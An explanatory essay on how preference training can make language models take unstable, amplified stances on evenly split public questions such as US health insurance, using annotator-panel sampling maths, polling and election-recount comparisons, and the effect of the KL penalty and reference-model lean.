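# How unstable are AI models' stances on issues where human opinion splits evenly?

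## Evenly split issues and how a model comes to take a side

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing and then adjust it so that people find its answers useful. Much of this adjustment is preference training, in which people pick the better of two answers to the same question and training shifts the model towards answers like those they picked. This works well when nearly everyone agrees about what a good answer looks like. But on a few questions, called evenly split issues, the relevant population divides close to 50-50 between two answers. If a model ends up on one side of such an issue, a slightly different group of judges might have put it on the other.

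How unstable are models' stances on these issues, and what should a model do by default when a user raises one? It could decline to take a side, describe how opinion is divided, or pick a side at random.

### From a poll question to a trained model

In November 2025 Gallup asked Americans whether they would prefer a government-run health care system or one "based mostly on private health insurance". (The quotation is from Gallup's questionnaire of the year before, which has interviewers rotate the order of the two options.) According to Gallup's *Cost Leads Americans' Top-of-Mind Healthcare Concerns*, 48 percent preferred the private system and 46 percent the government one. The sample was 1,321 adults, as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nearly 1 in 4 Americans believe US healthcare is in ‘crisis’*.

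The support share, written p, is the fraction of a population that prefers answer A to answer B. Among people with an opinion, private insurance has a support share of about 51 percent. The margin, the difference between the two sides' shares, is two points. Gallup reported a sampling error of ±4 points for the 1,001 people it interviewed in 2024, and a few hundred more interviews would not reduce that enough to show which side was really ahead.

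Now suppose a developer uses the same question in preference training. The model writes several candidate answers, including answer A, which argues for private insurance, and answer B, which argues for a government system. Annotators, the people who judge model answers, compare the two and mark the better one. The annotators whose judgements the developer uses are the panel, and they come from a larger annotator pool. An annotator who wants a government system may still choose A because it is clearer or better sourced, so assume that A and B differ only in the policy they support. If opinion on the panel matches opinion in the country, about 51 in every 100 annotators choose A.

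The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, under which only the difference between two scores matters:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A support share of 51 percent gives a gap of about 0.04, and a share of 90 percent gives a gap of about 2.2. So at this stage the scores still reflect a close vote, through a very small gap.

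In the last step the developer adjusts the language model to earn high scores without straying far from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before preference training. Training maximises

average score − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the distance is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), and β is the penalty strength. A large β holds the model near its starting point. A small β lets the scores dominate, and then even a small gap can move a great deal of probability from one answer to the other, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Some methods, among them direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model from the comparisons directly.

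Real pipelines are less precise than this. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers take a majority vote on each pair and train only on the winner, which makes a 51-49 split indistinguishable from a 90-10 split. Others filter out the pairs on which annotators disagree most, or give them less weight, a practice that Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe and criticise in *Position*. If a developer drops the health care pair for that reason, the model's answer has to come from comparisons on neighbouring subjects such as taxation, or from whatever lean the reference model already had. Annotators never saw most of the questions that users ask, so their influence on those answers is indirect and depends on how the reward model generalises from a sparse set of comparisons.

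### A stance is a probability

After training, the model has a probability for each possible reply to the health care question, rather than a single stored answer. A model's stance is the side it takes, measured by asking the same question repeatedly, each time in a new conversation, and counting how often it gives each answer.

Imagine two models that face the question 1,000 times. One argues for private insurance 510 times and for a government system 490 times. The other argues for private insurance 950 times. Their most likely answer is the same, yet their stances are very different, and a user who asks once cannot tell which model is replying. A flip is a change of the favoured answer from A to B, or back, when some input to training or testing changes. A move from 51 percent to 49 percent is a flip that hardly any user would notice. A move from 95 percent to 55 percent is no flip at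 all, though it changes what four users in ten hear. A count of flips therefore needs the probabilities beside it. (Some applications run a model with its randomness turned off, so that it gives more or less the same reply every time. There a 51 percent lean can come out as a fixed position, and the flip that nobody would have noticed becomes a complete reversal.)

### What can change a stance

Five things can move a model from one side to the other: a new panel from the same pool, a different pool, another random seed in training, another wording of the question, and a real change in public opinion. They are easy to confuse because each can produce the same flip.

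A new panel drawn from the same pool differs from the old one only by chance. If p is 51 percent, a panel of 100 people could easily contain 48 or 55 who prefer private insurance.

Changing the pool of annotators can have a larger effect, because groups differ systematically. In Gallup's 2024 survey, the country as a whole preferred private insurance to a government system by 49 percent to 46, but adults under 35 preferred the government system by 54 to 42, and those aged 55 and over preferred private insurance by 59 to 35. Women leaned narrowly towards the government system and men towards private insurance. The exact figures are rough because some of these groups are small (Gallup reached only 170 people under 35), but the difference between young and old is far too large to be a sampling accident. A developer that recruits mostly young annotators would probably get a majority for the government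 system however many it hired. The difference between parties is even larger, with 67 percent of Democrats and 18 percent of Republicans favouring a government-run system in Gallup's 2025 survey.

The random seed is the number a computer uses to generate the random elements of a training run, such as the order of the comparisons. Two runs on the same data with different seeds produce slightly different models. This hardly matters on most questions, but it might when the two scores differ by 0.04.

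Wording affects people as well as models, and the health care question splits opinion evenly only in Gallup's wording. When Pew Research Center (2025) offered more options in the same month, 35 percent of adults wanted a single national government programme, 31 percent a mix of government and private programmes, 26 percent only the existing Medicare and Medicaid programmes, and 7 percent no government involvement. Support is higher for "Medicare-for-all", the common name for proposals to put everyone on a national health plan. In KFF's *Current and Historical Public Opinion on Medicare-for-All* (2026), two-thirds of the public support it, although support shifts drastically once respondents hear the arguments of proponents and critics.

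Another poll, covered in Becker's Payer Issues' *A new wording test on 'Medicare for All'*, gave three groups of likely voters different descriptions of a Medicare-like plan. Net support, the share in favour minus the share against, was 28, 33 and 11 points. The plan with the least support would replace private insurance entirely and raise federal taxes to pay for it, so the poll tested different plans as much as different wordings. Similarly, when a model answers a reworded prompt differently, the rewording may have changed the question.

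Finally, public opinion changes over time. In 2010 Gallup found 61 percent in favor of private insurance and 34 percent in favor of a government system, and a panel drawn then would have been very unlikely to reverse that result. The gap later narrowed to a near tie in 2017 and again since 2024.

We cannot always tell which of these causes is at work. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 183* (2026) includes a long-running question that begins "If you had to choose" and offers a smaller government with fewer services or a bigger one with more. Almost everybody picks a side, much as annotators must when they compare two answers. Bigger government led 49% to 48% in 2023, and smaller government led by the same margin in 2024. A change that small could reflect a slight shift in opinion or just a different set of respondents. By November 2025, bigger government led 53% to 46% in a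 sample of 10,357 people, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The central question is whether a new panel or pool can flip a model's stance, because such a flip would mean that the model's side on a public controversy depended on who happened to do the judging. Stances can also change for other reasons. If a stance follows a real change in opinion, preference training is arguably doing its job. Sensitivity to seeds and wording is a nuisance, but it is a general problem that also affects answers about arithmetic and cooking. A researcher who trains one model on each of two panels and gets opposite stances cannot attribute the difference to the panels until repeated runs with different seeds show how much the stance varies anyway.

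### Kinds of even split

An even split can reflect ignorance of a fact or a disagreement about values, and the two call for different treatment. If half of a population believed that antibiotics kill viruses, a model should still say that they don't, whatever the annotators thought. The correction would come from a medical textbook, since a larger panel would only measure the ignorance more precisely. On abortion, Gallup found in 2021 that 47 percent of Americans called it morally acceptable and 46 percent morally wrong, and no reference work would bring the two sides together. (By May 2026 the figures were 49 and 41, so this split too has become less even.) Standard reward modelling does not distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues observe that it treats conflicting judgements as noisy observations of one common truth, which describes errors about antibiotics fairly well but is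 a poor description of disagreements about values.

The health insurance debate involves both facts and values. Evidence can show what each system costs and how long patients wait, but it can't settle how much personal choice to give up for equal access. The choice of a default matters for that tradeoff, because the public can remain divided over it even after a model corrects factual mistakes.

An even split across people also differs from indecision within each person. One group of 100 annotators might have 51 who firmly prefer answer A and 49 who firmly prefer B. In another group of 100, everyone might be undecided, with a 51 percent chance of choosing A on any given day. Support for A is 51 percent in both groups, and fitting a reward model to either would give the same gap of 0.04. If the developer asked both groups again next month, the firm group would give the same result, but the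 undecided group's majority could switch to B even with the same members.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers too readily assume annotators have firm preferences. They draw on survey research beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave essentially random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called such answers non-attitudes, meaning responses from people who have no opinion but reply anyway, out of politeness or to avoid looking ignorant. Later psychologists described a milder condition, in which people form a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices even though they carry the same information. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that picking the better of two concrete answers is often easier than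 stating a view on an abstract policy, and that most annotators probably do have a stable preference when one answer is plainly superior. They worry about value-laden comparisons, which are common on evenly split issues.

On health insurance, the evidence points mostly to real disagreement between people. Democrats and Republicans are 49 points apart, whereas they would answer alike if everyone were undecided. But KFF found that answers shifted when people heard arguments, which suggests that a fair number of those answers are not firmly held.

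### Annotators are one influence among several

Human annotators only partly determine what happens after the first stage of training. The reference model already has a lean from the text it learned from, and developers now mix human comparisons with written principles and judgements by other AI models. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and a model also makes comparisons that human annotators would otherwise have made.

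Divided opinion remains a problem under this approach. Halpern and colleagues remark that such a "constitution" itself combines people's views about principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. On health insurance, a principle of respect for individual choice and a principle of care for the worst off could favor opposite answers, and the judging model would have to weigh them somehow. Its verdict might be more repeatable than a human panel's but no closer to what the public thinks. Written principles can also remove annotators from the decision entirely. If a developer instructs its model to stay out of party politics, the model may give neither answer on health insurance, however a panel of 100 people would have voted.

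## How often a second panel would reverse a close vote

Suppose that 51 percent of a large annotator pool prefers answer A, which argues for private health insurance, over answer B. A developer draws 100 annotators from the pool at random. The number who choose A varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of about 5. If a coin toss settles ties, B wins in about 42 percent of draws.

### How large a panel has to be

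Write q for the chance that a panel's majority lands on the side that is in the minority in the pool. When support is close to half and the panel is not tiny, the bell curve gives a good approximation:

q ≈ Φ(−m√n)

Here n is the number of people on the panel, m is the margin as a fraction (0.02 for a 51-49 split), and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. At that margin, with 1,000 people, m√n is 0.63 and q is 26 percent. With 10,000, m√n is 2 and q is about 2 percent.

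For a panel to match the pool's majority 95 percent of the time, the margin times the square root of the panel size (m√n) has to reach 1.645. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of people a developer needs. The panel needs roughly 270 people when support is 55 percent, 6,800 when it is 51 percent and 27,000 when it is 50.5 percent.

Condorcet showed in 1785 that if every voter independently has the same better-than-even chance of picking the better of two options, a larger group (of odd size) is always more likely to get it right than a smaller one, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. Mossel (2020), in *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation*, notes that Condorcet used the result to argue for wider participation in decisions. The theorem holds even when each voter's chance is 50.5 percent, but a reliable majority would then take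 27,000 annotators, which is a lot to hire for one question. When the disagreement is about values, the "better" option can only mean the one that more of the pool prefers.

If the developer hires a second panel of the same size from the same pool, the two panels disagree when one is wrong and the other is right. Either panel could be the wrong one, and each case has probability q(1−q), so the chance that they disagree is 2q(1−q).

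| Support for A in the pool | People on each panel | Chance that one panel favours B | Chance that two panels disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 100 | 46% | 50% |
| 50.5% | 1,000 | 38% | 47% |
| 50.5% | 10,000 | 16% | 27% |
| 51% | 100 | 42% | 49% |
| 51% | 1,000 | 26% | 39% |
| 51% | 10,000 | 2% | 4% |
| 55% | 100 | 16% | 27% |
| 55% | 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.2% |

So on a 51-49 issue, a second panel of 100 contradicts the first about half the time. Whenever panels are right more often than not, two panels disagree more often than a single panel is wrong. Even if panels are large enough to be right 95 percent of the time, the second has nearly a one in ten chance of contradicting the first.

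Real panels are less reliable than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, a developer may show a given pair of answers to only three annotators. On a 51-49 issue, q is then 48.5 percent, and the developer has to hope that comparisons on related pairs make up for it. Second, the formula assumes that people judge independently. In their study of US elections, *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, Mulligan and Hunter (2001) suspect that the effective number of voters is smaller than the actual number, because people share circumstances and social circles. The same is probably true of annotators, and certainly true of several judgements by one annotator on one subject. If a panel of 1,000 provides only as much independent information as 500 people, q rises from 26 to 33 percent.

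Most questions, however, are not close. If support shares across a developer's questions were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, averaging 2q(1−q) over that range would give about 0.56/√n. Two panels of 100 would then disagree on about 6 percent of the questions, and two panels of 1,000 on about 2 percent. With panels of 100, nearly all disagreements would fall on questions with support between 40 and 60 percent, so sampling error is a serious problem for evenly split issues even though it is a small one for preference training as a whole.

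### Replacing part of a panel

A developer may well keep most of its annotators and replace only those who leave. To see how much this matters, we can consider a large panel voting on an issue on which opinion splits exactly evenly, with a fraction f of the members replaced by new people from the same pool.

Heilman (2020), in *Designing Stable Elections*, works through the equivalent problem for corrupted ballots. Each vote survives with probability ρ, and otherwise a fair coin redraws it. Swapping an annotator for a stranger from an evenly divided pool has the same effect as redrawing the vote, so ρ = 1−f. Count a win for A as +1 and a win for B as −1, and multiply the result before the change by the result after it. The product is +1 if the majority stays put and −1 if it flips. For a large electorate its average is (2/π) arcsin ρ, and the chance of a flip is half the difference between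 1 and that average:

chance of a flip = ½ − (1/π) arcsin(1−f) = arccos(1−f)/π

Replacing 1 percent of the panel flips the majority about 4.5 percent of the time, and replacing 10 percent flips it about 14 percent of the time. The chance of a flip rises to one in three when half the panel is replaced and one in two when everyone is. The last figure equals 2q(1−q) when q is one half.

Replacing a small fraction of the panel can thus reverse a close vote surprisingly often. As Mossel points out, the chance of a flip grows like the square root of the fraction replaced (roughly 0.45√f when f is small). This happens because the lead on an even issue is tiny to begin with. In a panel of 1,000, the lead is typically about 32 votes, and replacing 100 members typically moves it by about 14. If the developer let one annotator decide alone, a 10 percent chance of replacing that person would change the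 verdict only 5 percent of the time.

The formula does not depend on the panel size, n, so on an exactly even issue the majority is as likely to flip in a panel of 100,000 as in a panel of 1,000. When one side has a lead, larger panels are more stable. At 51 percent support, replacing a tenth of the members flips the majority about 12 percent of the time in a panel of 1,000 and about 2 percent of the time in a panel of 10,000.

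Reversals become more likely if a developer groups annotators, for example by country, takes the majority within each group, and then takes the majority of the groups. With many equally large groups, each evenly divided on the issue, replacing a tenth of the annotators flips the outcome about 25 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a single majority of all annotators. The US Electoral College works in much the same way, and Heilman finds that a small amount of random vote corruption is more than four times as likely to change its result as to change the result of a simple national majority vote.

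### A pool that differs from the public

The calculations so far assume that the pool splits the same way as the public. Suppose instead that 51 percent of the public prefers A but only 49 percent of the pool does. A panel of 100 then contradicts the public 58 percent of the time, a panel of 1,000 does so 74 percent of the time, and a panel of 10,000 does so 98 percent of the time. Hiring more people makes the result worse because a larger panel more reliably matches the pool's majority, which differs from the public's.

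Drawing a second panel would probably not reveal the mistake, because two panels of 10,000 from this pool would agree about 96 percent of the time, nearly always on the side that most of the public rejects. A stance can therefore be stable and still be wrong, if the aim is to match the public.

Two points is a modest difference. In Gallup's 2024 figures, among people with an opinion, adults under 35 were about eight points less favourable to private insurance than the country as a whole. A developer would need to know its pool very well to rule out a two-point lean on every subject users might raise, and most of those subjects have no good poll to compare the pool with.

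### Why recounts are so much steadier

Recounts rarely change the winner of a close election. *An analysis of statewide election recounts, 2000-2023* (Otis and Huang, 2024), a report for the electoral reform group FairVote, found 36 statewide recounts among 6,929 US general elections. Only three changed the winner, and in all three the first count had put the leading candidates within 0.06 percent of each other. Most of the 6,929 elections were not close, so a fairer comparison uses the 15 recounts in which the first margin was 0.1 percent or less. Twelve of those 15 left the winner in place.

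The latest of the three reversals was the 2008 Senate race in Minnesota. The Republican incumbent, Norm Coleman, led the Democrat, Al Franken, by 215 votes after the first count, but Franken finished 225 votes ahead after a hand recount and months of legal argument. The swing was 440 votes out of more than 2.9 million ballots (Ohlemacher, 2024, *Don't count on a recount to change the winner in close elections*).

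A recount moves so few votes because officials read the same ballots again. They catch some human errors and argue over odd marks, such as a Minnesota ballot, which they rejected, where the voter had filled in the dot for Franken and also written in "Lizard People". The equivalent in preference training would be to check the recorded judgements for clerical mistakes, which would also rarely change a majority.

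Using a second panel is like holding an election again with different voters. If Minnesota had drawn a new random sample of voters, of the same size, from a population divided exactly as the first count was, Franken would have come out ahead about 45 percent of the time. Nobody has run an election that way, but Rhode Island came fairly close in 1978. Mulligan and Hunter found a state senate race there that ended 4,110 to 4,110. After a dispute over one ballot, the state held the election again two months later, and one candidate won by 2,546 to 2,038, a margin of 11 points. Turnout had fallen by almost half, so the two elections differed in who voted as well as when.

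A recent Ohio state legislative race shows the difference between adding ballots and recounting them. ABC News' *Recount nearing completion in Ohio county* (2026) reports that the result appeared to reverse when officials added more than 2,500 ballots they had left out of the final results. A recount then confirmed the new winner, according to Mock's *Recount confirms win for Ohio Democrat who flipped state House seat* (2026).

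### What polls get wrong

Pollsters' work is much closer to a developer's. They contact a limited number of people, decide whose answers to count, and infer which side is ahead. In elections, they can also compare their estimates with the results.

*Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues, 2018) compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of campaigns with the results of 608 US state-level elections held between 1998 and 2014. A typical poll of 800 people has a stated margin of error of ±3.5 points, which implies a typical miss of about 1.8 points in a candidate's share of the vote. The actual typical miss (the root mean square error) was about twice that, at 3.5 points. The polls' 95 percent confidence intervals contained the result for only 73 percent of Senate polls, 74 percent of polls for governor and 88 percent of presidential polls.

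In a 51-49 contest, a poll of 800 people would show the wrong side ahead about 29 percent of the time based on the stated margin of error, and about 39 percent of the time based on the measured error.

Much of the extra error is common to all the polls of a given election. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues estimate this shared error at about 2 points on average, and they suspect that pollsters have trouble reaching the same groups and use similar methods to guess who will vote. As with the biased pool described earlier, averaging more polls doesn't remove it. If shared errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average of even an unlimited number of polls would show the wrong leader in a 51-49 contest about a third of the time. Polls taken a month before the vote were about as accurate as those taken a week before, so changing opinions don't explain the errors well.

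Polls of later elections had similar errors. *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), reports errors in the margin between the two parties, which shifts by two points for each one-point error in a party's share. Polls missed the margin by an average of 3.3 points in 2024, which AAPOR calls a good year, compared with 5.3 points in 2020 and 5.2 in 2016. All three averages exceed the two-point margin of a 51-49 split. The polls also understated support for Republicans in all three years.

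In the 2026 midterms they understated Democrats instead. *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026) puts the Democrats' lead in late national House polls at about 9 points, when the party was on track to win by about 14. *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that, across six close Senate races, five polling organisations missed the final margin by averages ranging from 2.10 to 7.15 points.

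Pollsters still disagree about the cause. Morris, who runs a poll, thinks most good samples were politically representative and blames the models pollsters used to predict which respondents would vote. A developer could skew a representative panel in a similar way if it discards annotators who seem careless or weights some judgements more than others, since the people it drops may differ politically from those it keeps.

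The comparison with polling is imperfect because pollsters, unlike developers, have to predict who will turn out. Still, pollsters put a lot of effort into matching their samples to the public, and they can check their methods against election results every two years. A developer has no comparable result that would reveal a five-point error in its panel.

### Ties and deciding votes

If the pool is evenly split and a panel has an even number of members, n, the chance of an exact tie, in which changing one annotator's vote would decide the result, is about √(2/(πn)). That is 8 percent for a panel of 100, 2.5 percent for 1,000 and 0.8 percent for 10,000. Heilman derives the same expression for the chance that one voter can change the outcome of an election when everyone else votes by coin toss. With 100 million voters, that chance is around one in ten thousand, which seems far too high for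 a real election.

If the coin has a known bias, the estimated chance of a near-tie becomes implausibly low. For 100,000 voters who each choose one side with probability 61 percent, Mulligan and Hunter report a chance with more than a thousand zeros after the decimal point. Both this estimate and the fair-coin estimate are wrong because they treat the support share as known in advance. In *The Probability of Being Decisive*, Fischer (1999) credits the correct treatment to a 1975 article by Good and Mayer, which he says other scholars ignored and then forgot. Chamberlain and Rothschild (1981) also let the support share vary in *A note on the probability of casting a decisive vote*.

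The correction is simple. Let f(½) be the density of the forecast at an even split, in other words how plausible it is, before the vote, that support is almost exactly half. The possible results for n voters are 1/n apart, so the chance of an exact tie is about

f(½)/n

This chance falls much faster with size than 1/√n does. In *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) used the density from a statistical forecast of the 1992 presidential election, which gave the Democrats 51.5 percent of the popular vote, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points, and predicted a turnout of 92 million. The chance of an exact tie in the popular vote was about 1 in 13 million. Accounting for the Electoral College, one vote in a typical state had about a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election.

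Gelman and colleagues also object to earlier models, including Chamberlain and Rothschild's, because they did not fit the uncertainty to actual elections. A proof by the philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), makes the result less dependent on any particular forecast. It shows that the probability of casting a decisive vote can't be much lower than 1 in n, as long as the distribution of possible vote shares has a single peak and the underdog has a real chance.

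Actual ties are about as rare as this suggests. Among 16,577 US House elections between 1898 and 1992, Mulligan and Hunter found no ties and one race decided by a single vote. Among 40,036 state legislative elections, they found two ties and seven one-vote wins. About one in every 15,000 votes in the state elections went to a candidate who tied or won by one vote.

The right formula for a panel depends on what the developer knows. On health insurance, where polls already show the country close to evenly split, the coin-toss formula is about right, and a panel of 100 has roughly an 8 percent chance of a tie. The second formula is better for a question nobody has polled. If every support share from 0 to 100 percent is equally plausible, f(½) is 1 and a panel of 100 ties about 1 percent of the time. A developer who trains on majority verdicts needs a rule for breaking ties, such as drawing lots,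 which election laws often use.

### Close results as accidental experiments

Economists have used very close elections as substitutes for experiments because so little separates the winner from the loser. David Lee argued in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections* (2008) that candidates who barely win are, on average, just like candidates who barely lose, as long as nobody can control the vote total precisely. Comparing the two groups then shows the effect of winning itself, for instance on a party's chances at the next election.

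Devin Caughey and Jasjeet Sekhon challenged this in 2011. They found that in US House races since the 1940s, narrow winners already had more money and experience than narrow losers before the vote. Andrew Eggers and colleagues replied in 2015 with a study of more than 40,000 close races from the United States and other countries. They found no comparable pattern outside the House races that Caughey and Sekhon had studied. So Lee's assumption seems to hold in most places, but it needs checking each time.

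Close results can also change after the vote. Mulligan and Hunter found that state legislative races with margins of 0 to 4 votes were noticeably rarer than races with margins of 20 to 24, although chance alone should make them about equally common. They checked ten official ties and one-vote wins in old newspapers and found that half had a different final result. In a 1978 North Dakota race, a further recount gave the seat to the other candidate. Officials and candidates evidently examine the ballots much more carefully when the count is close.

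A panel drawn at random from an evenly divided pool meets Lee's condition better than most elections, because nobody campaigns for its votes. Researchers could compare models trained on panels that narrowly favoured A with models trained on panels that narrowly favoured B, and treat the difference as an effect of the panel. The comparison would fail if the developer collected extra judgements whenever a result looked close or surprising, because the winning side would then depend partly on when the developer stopped.

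## How training turns a small margin into a strong stance

Suppose a developer trains two models that differ only in the panels whose preferences were used to train them. One panel preferred answer A, the case for private insurance, by 51 to 49, and the other preferred answer B by the same margin. At common training settings, the first model gives answer A about 60 percent of the time and the second about 40 percent, or even 98 and 2 percent. If training copied the panels' preferences exactly, the figures would be 51 and 49 percent.

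### From a support share to a stance

These figures follow from a formula that Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive in two steps. The first step concerns the reward model. For a single pair of answers, the score gap that best fits the panel's choices is the one that predicts them in the right proportion, so under the Bradley–Terry model

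r(A) − r(B) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The second step is the adjustment of the language model. Let a be the probability that the reference model gives answer A rather than B, and x the same probability after training. Training looks for the x that maximises the average score minus β times the distance from the reference model, which for two answers is

x·r(A) + (1 − x)·r(B) − β [x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a))]

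Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(x / (1 − x)) = ln(a / (1 − a)) + (1/β) ln(p / (1 − p))

Each of these logarithms is a log-odds, which is zero at an even split, positive when A is ahead and negative when B is. So the trained model's log-odds equal the reference model's log-odds plus 1/β times the panel's log-odds. The chance of answer A is therefore proportional to a × p^(1/β), and the chance of B to (1 − a) × (1 − p)^(1/β). Direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model, has the same optimum.

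According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the support shares to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, the resulting stances are as follows.

| Support for A | Stance at β = 1 | Stance at β = 0.1 | Stance at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 50.5% | 55% | 88% |
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
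| 52% | 52% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | nearly 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |

(Some papers define β the other way up. Halpern and colleagues, for example, multiply the distance by 1/β, so a larger β in their notation lets the scores dominate, and their β of 10 is a β of 0.1 here.)

At 50 percent support, the slope of the curve is exactly 1/β. With β at 0.1, each extra point of support therefore adds about ten points to the stance at first. With β at 0.01, the slope starts at 100, but the curve flattens quickly because the stance can't exceed 100 percent. Almost the whole change from one side to the other then happens between 49 and 51 percent support.

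So the strength of a stance is a poor guide to the size of the majority behind it. A model that argues for private insurance 98 percent of the time might reflect 60 percent support at β = 0.1 or 51 percent support at β = 0.01.

If an application always gives the most likely answer, the curve becomes a step for any value of β, with a stance of 0 percent on one side of the tipping point and 100 percent on the other. This is exact for one-word answers, such as "private" or "government". Longer answers are less predictable, because picking the most likely word each time doesn't always produce the most likely answer overall.

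*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already described this bias. With no penalty, they point out, a 51-49 split leads the model to give the majority's answer every time. With β at 0.1, 70 percent support is enough to push the stance above 99 percent. Better data would not solve the problem, because the bias remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. Xiao and colleagues add that real reward models often get the size of the gaps wrong, and β may then partly correct them. For instance, if a reward model showed only half the gap that the panel's choices implied, a β of 0.5 would bring the stance back to the panel's share.

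The penalty allows so much amplification because it both keeps the model close to the reference model and is the only part of the objective that rewards variety, as Slocum and colleagues explain. A developer who lowers β so that the scores can change the model also removes most of the incentive to keep giving more than one answer. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting closeness and variety separately, which can make a model's answers proportional to support.

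Amplification is often desirable, though. If 80 percent of annotators know that antibiotics don't kill viruses, a model shouldn't claim the opposite one time in five. At β = 0.1, the formula reduces that to about one time in a million. Slocum and colleagues similarly note that overweighting the majority filters out random error, much as a majority vote would. They add that annotators disagreed 37 percent of the time in their training dataset, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise. But the same β also applies to disagreements about values, where the 49 percent have not made a mistake.

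### What happens to sampling error

Training magnifies the sampling error in a panel's support share as well as the real margin. On an evenly split issue, the standard error of the log-odds is 2/√n for n independent judgements, or 0.1 for 400 judgements. Training multiplies this error by 1/β, so it becomes 1 when β is 0.1 and 10 when β is 0.01.

Suppose the pool divides exactly evenly, but 210 of 400 annotators happen to choose A, one standard error above half. At β = 0.1, the model then argues for private insurance 73 percent of the time. If 190 had chosen A, it would do so 27 percent of the time. At β = 0.01, the same two panels produce models that almost always argue for the side their panel favoured. About 83 percent of panels of 400 would produce a model that gives one of the two answers at least nine times in ten at β = 0.01, compared with about 3 percent at β = 0.1.

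The penalty strength β affects how much each flip matters to users, but if the reference model is even, β does not affect how often a new panel causes a flip. The model favours whichever answer its panel favoured, so two panels of 400 from an exactly even pool lead to opposite stances half the time at any β.

Hiring more annotators helps, but the number of judgements needed grows quickly as β falls. To keep the stance between 40 and 60 percent in 95 percent of draws from an evenly split pool, a developer would need about 9,300 judgements on this one issue at β = 0.1 and about 930,000 at β = 0.01.

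### The pull of the reference model

So far the reference model has been neutral, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose it favours private insurance 70-30 before preference training begins. The formula then puts the tipping point, the support share at which the trained model is even, at

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −β ln(0.7 / 0.3)

With β at 0.1, this is about 47.9 percent, so the majority for a government system has to pass 52.1 percent before the trained model argues for that system more often than not. If 51 percent of the panel prefers a government system, the reference model's lean outweighs that majority, and the trained model still argues for private insurance 61 percent of the time.

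A smaller β weakens this pull. At β = 0.01 the tipping point is 49.8 percent, so the panel's majority determines the model's side unless the vote is extremely close. On evenly split issues, a developer who lowers β therefore makes the model's side depend less on the text it learned from and more on who happened to be on the panel, and also makes the stance more extreme.

The pull toward the reference model also makes stances look more stable. With an evenly split pool, panels of 400, β = 0.1 and a 70-30 reference model, two panels lead to opposite stances about 32 percent of the time, down from 50 percent. A developer who tested the model only by hiring new panels might mistake the extra agreement for evidence of a public majority, when it comes from starting both runs with the same reference model.

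Such leans can be strong. Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the two answers. One answer often had close to 100 percent of the pair's combined probability. The reward models' preferences between the same answers were far less extreme. If the reference model favored one answer 99 to 1 and β were 0.1, the other answer would need 61 percent support to overcome that advantage.

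These ratios probably exaggerate the lean on most issues. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains much of the imbalance, since the probability of a text is the product of its words' probabilities and shrinks as the text gets longer. A model might defend private insurance half the time, yet very rarely write any particular long defence of it. Its stance depends on the total probability of all the answers on each side. The formula would apply to those totals if every answer on a side earned the same score.

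### The voting rules inside training

A panel usually judges more than two candidate answers, so a single support share can't describe its preferences. Halpern and colleagues show that fitting a reward model to pairwise choices amounts to a form of the Borda count, a voting method. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival.

At the best fit, the reward model's average predicted win rate for each answer equals the answer's actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers in the same order as their actual win rates. Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual win rates to a 1929 paper on tournament results by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The equality assumes that there are many comparisons and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

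The Borda count matters for evenly split issues because it favours compromise. Add a third candidate to the health care question, a balanced answer that explains the case for each system, and suppose the annotators rank the three answers like this:

| Share of annotators | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Private insurance | Balanced | Government system |
| 5% | Balanced | Private insurance | Government system |
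| 5% | Balanced | Government system | Private insurance |
| 45% | Government system | Balanced | Private insurance |

Annotators split evenly on the issue itself, with 50 percent preferring the private insurance answer to the government one. Only 10 percent rank the balanced answer first, but it beats each of the others 55-45, because everyone who ranks one side's answer first prefers the balanced answer to the other side's. This makes its score about 0.2 higher than theirs. If the reference model gives the three answers equally often, the trained model gives the balanced one about 79 percent of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01.

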